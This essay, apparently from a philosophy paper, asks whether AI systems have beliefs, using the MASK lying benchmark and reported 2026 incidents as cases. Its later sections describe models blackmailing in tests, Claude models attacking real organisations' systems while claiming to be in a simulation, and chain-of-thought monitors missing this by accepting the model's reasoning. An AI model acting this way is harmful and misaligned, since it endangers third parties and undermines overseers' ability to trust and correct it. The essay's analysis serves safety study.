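Good prediction doesn't prove that a belief is real, though people often treat it as proof. Someone has probably made this mistake if their only evidence is success rates for a single system. Smolin and Wilder avoid it by claiming only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models. An interpretivist might object that believing is just being predictable in this way. That would make the attribution true, but we have to establish its truth before we start grading. Prediction does bear on the similarity criterion when findings about some believers also hold for others.

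We can also easily count one finding under two criteria. Suppose researchers change a state in Sydney's assistant, and beer disappears from the shopping list. This is evidence about causation. If they also conclude from it that the state is about her fridge, they have used the result twice, because changing a state about her message could have removed beer too. To catch this mistake, we can cross out one finding and see how many entries lose their support.

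The cake case comes close to this, because the oven code supports both the claim that the model has the belief and the belief's grade on causation. Using it twice is legitimate here because the attribution depends on what the trained model does, while the causal grade depends on how that differs from what the model did before training.

Another mistake is to hold AI systems to a standard that people fail. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes the objection that a language model's output can't reflect stable states that play the role of beliefs, because the model may answer different users or prompts inconsistently. The paper replies that such states would help a system predict text and solve problems, so whether it has them is largely an empirical question.

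Grzankowski and colleagues call this kind of objection the robustness strategy, and they think it is sometimes sound. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the answers. But we don't treat every human failure this way. People readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Similarly, people who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it.

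It is a mistake to excuse people but not a model when both fail the same test. Excusing both would make the test pointless, so we should find out why each failed. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues attribute this to the way models receive text, in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of single letters. We could test that explanation by giving a model the letters separately. If it then counted them correctly, its earlier failure would be evidence about its input and very little evidence about its beliefs.

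Whether something has a property doesn't depend on how real the property is, so some people are wrong to infer from "human beliefs are not fully real" that anything may be called a believer. Being a head of state is not a natural property, but Sydney isn't a head of state. Schwitzgebel mentions fish as another unnatural category. A whale is not a fish, even though no single branch of the evolutionary tree contains all the fish and nothing else.

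Schwitzgebel suggests that anti-realists have no metaphysical reason to resist a convenient change in how we use the word "belief". That seems right, but if people began to call thermostats believers, they would be adopting a new standard, not discovering that thermostats met the old one. Posłajko also rejects the inference, which is why he denies that a talking robot vacuum cleaner is a believer. A good way to detect this mistake is to ask what would make a belief attribution false, since anyone who can't answer isn't saying anything about the system.

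### Whether low grades set AI systems apart

If human beliefs get low grades, low grades alone can't distinguish AI systems from people. This parity argument assumes that we should judge machines by the same standards as people unless there is a reason not to, a principle Grzankowski and colleagues trace to Alan Turing. People have beliefs even if Posłajko is right that those beliefs are not natural enough to count as real. So we can't conclude that a language model has no beliefs just because its beliefs would not be real in his sense either.

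The argument is valid, but realists reject its premise. If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right about the laws of belief change, for example, human beliefs score much higher on similarity, and a model whose states followed no such laws would differ from people in an important way. The parity argument therefore can't reassure anyone who thinks human beliefs are real. It works best against someone who accepts Posłajko's view of people but treats the same result as a defect specific to machines.

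Two beliefs can also get equally low grades for different reasons. The belief about Kennedy grades low mainly because the people who hold it have so little in common, while the belief about cakes grades low on content because the model's only source for the claim was invented texts. A critic could accept that both beliefs are far from fully real and still argue that AI systems have a particular problem with content.

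The bored student also learned about Kennedy and Harvard from a text, and only half read it. But he has been inside schools and seen politicians on television, so the concepts he used to understand the page didn't all come from reading. That gives him an advantage over a model trained only on text, though it concerns the rest of what he knows more than this one belief. A care robot that handles the pills and sees the drawer might have better-grounded beliefs about them than the student has about Harvard.

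The parity argument also gives us no reason to say that a model believes something. It removes one objection, but the attribution still has to meet the ordinary standards, however well the model's states do on the three criteria.

Even when a model's belief and a person's get similar grades, the evidence that the belief explains behavior may soon be stronger for the model, because researchers can rerun a model but not a person. This wouldn't make the model's belief more real than Sydney's belief about her beer, because hers might deserve the same grade if we could test it as thoroughly.

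## Using attributions that are helpful but not shown to be real

Sydney can plan her week by assuming that her assistant believes the fridge is empty, although nobody has tested that belief on any of the three criteria. Many other attributions to AI systems also predict well but have low or unknown grades. People will probably keep making these attributions, so we should ask what people could mean by them.

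Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sorts views by whether AI systems have any mental states and whether it is appropriate to talk as if they do. On "mindless machines" views, they have none and the talk is inappropriate. On "mere roleplay" views, the talk is literally false but useful. Shevlin finds the "minimal cognitive agents" view the most promising. On this view, some of the talk may be literally true, at least for beliefs, desires and intentions.

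### Treating the belief as a fiction

Fictionalists about belief think that belief attributions are true only within a kind of story. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (Datteri, 2024) compares them to the remark that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, which is short for saying that he lives there in Conan Doyle's stories. The philosopher Adam Toon defends fictionalism about human minds too, in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He thinks that talk of beliefs helps us make sense of what people do by treating them as if they had something like written notes in their heads.

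Mallory bases his make-believe account of chatbots on the philosopher Kendall Walton's work. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we pretend that Italy is a boot, and learn where Crotone is. Similarly, a user pretends that a character called Siri has told her the film starts at eight, and learns when it starts. Mallory makes the same point about pocket calculators. We can pretend to ask a calculator questions and learn from its "answers" because its display reliably matches the correct results, even though it doesn't know what numerals mean.

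Mallory's account is about the meaning of a chatbot's words, but it extends easily to belief. When Sydney says the assistant believes her fridge is empty, she might be pretending the assistant is a clerk who has noted this, to say quickly what its lists will look like.

We still need to know why the pretence predicts so well. In a novel, the author has a mind and makes the characters act accordingly. Shevlin considers the reply that a chatbot's text is like the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse", in which each player adds to a text after seeing only a fragment of it, so nobody intends the result. He thinks the comparison fits models without fine-tuning, which drift between voices, but not current assistants, which keep a steady character and take in new information.

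Fictionalists have a better reply in the calculator example, which shows that a pretence can be informative with no mind behind it. But we can explain what makes the calculator reliable, and a fictionalist about the assistant also has to explain what connects Sydney's fridge with the shopping list. If the explanation is an inner state that tracks the fridge and controls the list, a representationalist will say that this state is the belief. Fictionalism is therefore a way to use the attribution while we wait for the evidence, but we still need the evidence.

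Shevlin also objects that pretending is hard to keep up in practice. Reading a novel with ironic detachment is easy, but the makers of companion chatbots often design them to wear that detachment down with emotive language and relationship-building techniques, so users who want to keep pretending have to resist constantly.

### Marking the word

Another option is to use a weaker term, such as Schwitzgebel's belief*. Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" in a similar way: a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretivists and representationalists can both use the term, although interpretivists will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, and representationalists will want to examine the system's internals before agreeing.

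These terms would work well in a robot's manual, where the writer can define them once. Schwitzgebel doubts that people would keep using them in conversation, because an asterisk is hard to pronounce. He expects people to drop it, and eventually "the robot believes the pills are in the drawer" would no longer sound like an extended use of "believes." Whether robots *really* believe things would then seem like a philosopher's quibble. This doesn't worry him much, but someone who never saw the asterisk might assume that the robot has an inner life.

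The marks are also unrelated to the three criteria. A belief* could turn out to meet all of them, so an asterisk is a poor way to indicate that a belief is "not shown to be real". It would be clearer to add what tests have shown, for example that the robot goes to a different drawer when an engineer changes the stored location.

### Extending the word by degrees

Shevlin would rather keep the ordinary word and accept that it applies to different things to different degrees. He starts from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. In English, "swim" applies only to certain ways of moving through water, whereas "fly" applies to birds, helicopters and rockets. Shevlin calls concepts like "swim" deep, because they depend on how a thing works, and concepts like "fly" shallow.

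Mental imagery seems to be deep. Some people who report having no mental images can still work out whether two drawings show the same object rotated, and we say they do this without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Nausea is probably deep too, so a chatbot that reports feeling sick is almost certainly wrong. Shevlin thinks belief is much shallower, since we attribute it mostly from stable patterns of behaviour.

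He also suggests replacing the yes-or-no question with several scales, such as how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states, and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs vary on these scales. A belief about where you left your glasses changes easily and matters little, unlike most religious convictions. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but don't fit this into the rest of what they think about the world. The philosopher Andy Egan places such delusions halfway between belief and imagination. A chess computer's "beliefs" score low on how freely they combine, because they concern only the game. Those of a language model cover almost every subject, though many of them disappear when the conversation ends.

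This is the most informative of the three options if the speaker says which scale they mean. Sydney would learn very little from "the assistant believes it to some extent", but she would know what to expect if she were told "it believes it for this conversation, and will change its mind if you correct it". However, Shevlin deliberately sets aside what gives a state its content, so a system could do well on all his scales and we still wouldn't know whether it met the third criterion.

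### Whether we should extend it

Posłajko thinks we can reshape a concept to suit our needs if it has no hidden essence, so he asks both whether we can call robots believers and whether we should.

Dennett gave a reason for caution in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*. He argued that making fake people should be a serious offence, like making fake money, because people can hardly help taking the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and a society that can't tell real people from fakes loses the trust it depends on. This is largely consistent with his earlier view that anyone may take the stance where it predicts well, since his warning was about companies that exploit our readiness to take it. Labelling chatbots clearly as machines would meet much of that concern, even if everyone went on saying that chatbots believe things.

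Shevlin suggests the narrower rule that developers should keep chatbots from claiming mental states they plausibly lack. Under this rule, a chatbot could say that it believes the shop closes at six, but not that it is heartbroken.

Posłajko would also change the purpose of belief attributions, including those about people. We now use them both to explain what caused an action and to show what reasons there were for it. He would drop the causal explanation and keep the justification. That may suit someone with weak evidence about causation, but it is awkward for machines. If "it believed the drawer was full" justifies what a robot did, people who say it are partly excusing the robot, even if they don't mean to.

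### What people mean when they say that a machine believes something

Datteri shows that one sentence can mean many things. When someone watching a small robot called NAO says, "NAO believes that this is an apple," the speaker might hold any of the following views.

| Stance | What the speaker thinks |
|---|---|
| Realism | NAO has this belief |
| Eliminativism | NAO has no beliefs, and the remark had some other purpose |
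| Reductionism | NAO is in a physical or computational state that makes the remark reasonable, such as its object detector reporting "apple" |
| Fictionalism | NAO has this belief in a story we are making up |
| Agnosticism | No opinion about whether NAO has beliefs |

He treats instrumentalism separately, as a decision rather than an opinion. To make predictions, an instrumentalist accepts that NAO has the belief, much as a mathematician may assume a premise to see what follows.

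Researchers who study how people interact with robots often say that people attribute mental states to robots without committing themselves to whether those states are real. Datteri replies that attributing a belief to the robot NAO means believing that NAO has it, so people who say "NAO believes this" without that commitment haven't attributed anything. This is partly a dispute about the word "attribute", but it also has a practical consequence. A questionnaire that records which sentences people agree with can't show whether they believe the robot has the mental states described.

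Surveys have mostly measured whether people think chatbots are conscious. Shevlin reports two examples. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a greater than zero chance of having conscious experiences, which would include anyone who put the chance at one in a thousand. In a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Neither survey shows what people mean when they say that a chatbot "believes" something, and most of us will readily say that of a chatbot we think feels nothing.

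People's actions can be better evidence of what they believe than their words. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who announced in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was conscious, tried to get it a lawyer, so he evidently meant it. The case of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary is more doubtful. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how easily people fall into delusion.

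Mallory thinks she was playing along. If she had really believed the program was a new kind of person, we would expect her to worry about switching it off at night, or to be amazed that it cared about her private life. Audiences also cry over characters they know are invented. Mallory admits that he wasn't there and Weizenbaum was, but Mallory is right to look at behaviour outside the conversation, which a sincere belief affects and a pretence mostly doesn't.

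### Telling a lie from a mistake or a performance

Sydney's choice among these options hardly affects her shopping, but the choice matters a great deal when someone accuses an AI system of lying, because a speaker lies only if they believe that what they say is false. If the assistant says there is beer in the fridge and there is none, it may have lied, made a mistake, or been playing a role.

Richard Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (2025) to separate lies from mistakes. They first ask a model a neutral question more than once and treat a consistent answer as what the model believes. They then ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something else. If the new answer contradicts the belief, they count it as a lie. A model that is consistently wrong about a date and repeats the wrong date under pressure has made a mistake but hasn't lied.

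This is a sensible design, but it assumes that the model still holds the belief from the first setting in the second. Smith and colleagues give an example in which the MASK prompt supplies the relevant fact. The prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a passage of fiction, describing how it snapped to attention before assuring the President that everything was safe. This would count as dishonest under MASK, but Gemini may never have believed that there was a President to deceive.

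Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Three of them judged most kinds much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that the question may have raised doubts that weren't there before. But when they told models to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the role.

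By contrast, when the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so obedience alone doesn't explain this well. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere when it falsely said "I am Qwen", and a lie detector would have been right not to flag it.

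Smith and colleagues trace the difficulty to how we normally work out beliefs. If we know what a dog wants and see what it does, we can infer what it believes about the food on the table. We are often unsure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so one action fits many combinations of belief and desire. A chatbot also only talks. We can catch a person lying when her actions contradict her words, but if a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements and no obvious reason to trust one over the other.

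Some ways of wording attributions make this harder. A model that consistently lied about Sydney's fridge would deny that it was empty whenever she asked, which seems to count against the model's having the belief* that the fridge is empty. Schwitzgebel could answer that the pattern holds only when nothing interferes, just as a woman who hates plaid dungarees might not say so if she wants to spare a friend's feelings. But then we need separate evidence that something is interfering. Fictionalists can say that the character lied, but this won't help a developer work out what to fix.

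If we looked for false statements instead of deception, we would still have to separate falsehoods the model recognises from honest mistakes. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, is more useful. Smith and colleagues accept that a plan to deceive in this reasoning is usually good evidence of deception in current models, but the absence of such a plan doesn't prove honesty.

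The reasons a model writes down don't always drive what it does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online essay, describes tests in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had almost no effect on how often they blackmailed. In Claude Opus 4.1, deleting an instruction to think about what the situation meant for its goals cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

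### Models that said they were in a simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them online. In its first account, Anthropic said that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious code to a public software repository "believing it was part of a simulation".

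In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. The claim had also worked as an excuse for the model, because if the model was sincerely mistaken, most of the blame falls on whoever left it connected. The July report had described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

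Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated. It might have believed this, paid little attention to whether it was true, or known it was false. Anthropic used several methods to find out which. The table compares the results with what we would expect from a model that sincerely believed it was in a simulation and would not knowingly have harmed anyone real.

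| Test | What we would expect from a sincere and careful model | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the model from a point in the incident, with clearer evidence that the target is real | It attacks less often | It mentioned possible real harm more often but attacked about as much, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Show single pieces of evidence from the incident to other instances | They also take them for signs of a simulation | They were much more likely to see signs of a real system |
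| Question the model about what it did | Its answers are consistent | Its answers varied, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Examine its internal activity | The activity matches its statements | Weak signs that some statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it |

The second result is less damaging than it looks, because the other instances saw each piece of evidence without the earlier context, whereas the original had read instructions saying that everything was simulated. Someone who has been told she is on a film set would reasonably assume that a policeman there is an actor. The first result matters most because it tests whether the supposed belief affected the attack.

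Even the first result doesn't show that Mythos 5 had no such belief. Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to its target being real, values finishing the task at *B*, and counts harm to a real target as a loss of *H*. It expects to gain more by attacking than by stopping if *B* > *pH*, or *p* < *B*/*H*. With invented figures of *B* = 1 and *H* = 100, the model stops once *p* reaches 1%. If instead *H* = 1.25, it stops only at 80%. If *p* starts at 10%, the first model never attacks, but the second does and continues after new evidence raises *p* to 50%, even though it sincerely thought at the start that it was probably in a simulation.

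The second model behaves much as Mythos 5 did, and so would a model that ignored the question until it had no choice. The attack didn't depend on thinking a simulation was likely in either case, since the model would also have attacked at even odds. Anthropic blamed both recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The reruns are good evidence of recklessness, but they can't show by themselves how much of the problem was biased reasoning.

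To measure the belief separately, researchers would need harmless choices whose results depend on whether the surroundings are real. Mythos 5 remarked several times that its next step would work either way, so researchers can't infer from those steps what it expected. They could instead offer it two harmless ways to continue, one that works only in a simulation and one that works only on the real internet. Its choice would show whether it thought it was in a simulation, regardless of how much it cared about harm.

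An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When the model later realised its mistake, it stopped its attack at once, as we would expect if the belief had been guiding it. But in most reruns the model continued the attack, so stopping may have been chance, and what was true of one instance may not hold for the model in general.

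Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack, because the company shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is better evidence for a belief that influenced behaviour than anything Mythos 5 wrote about simulations, although the belief was about permission rather than whether the company was real.

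The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test. In August, AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. It then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In the replays, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately.

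This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model may not believe its prompt. The model might have taken the sentence about a real person as another detail of the exercise. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treats tests as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. A model that does this is neither deceived about its surroundings nor indifferent to real harm.

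Newer models are also hard to interpret. In the October replays, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so they may have been more careful or just more suspicious. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

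Accepting a model's account of its own beliefs can also make a safeguard fail. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that also checked whether the addresses the model contacted were real would not have needed to determine what the model believed.

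The choice of explanation also affects the remedy. If a false belief had caused the attacks, developers could prevent similar ones by giving models accurate information about their surroundings. For Opus 4.7, information about what it was authorised to do might have been enough. Clearer signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did, so developers would also have to change how much weight it gives to the possibility of harming someone.
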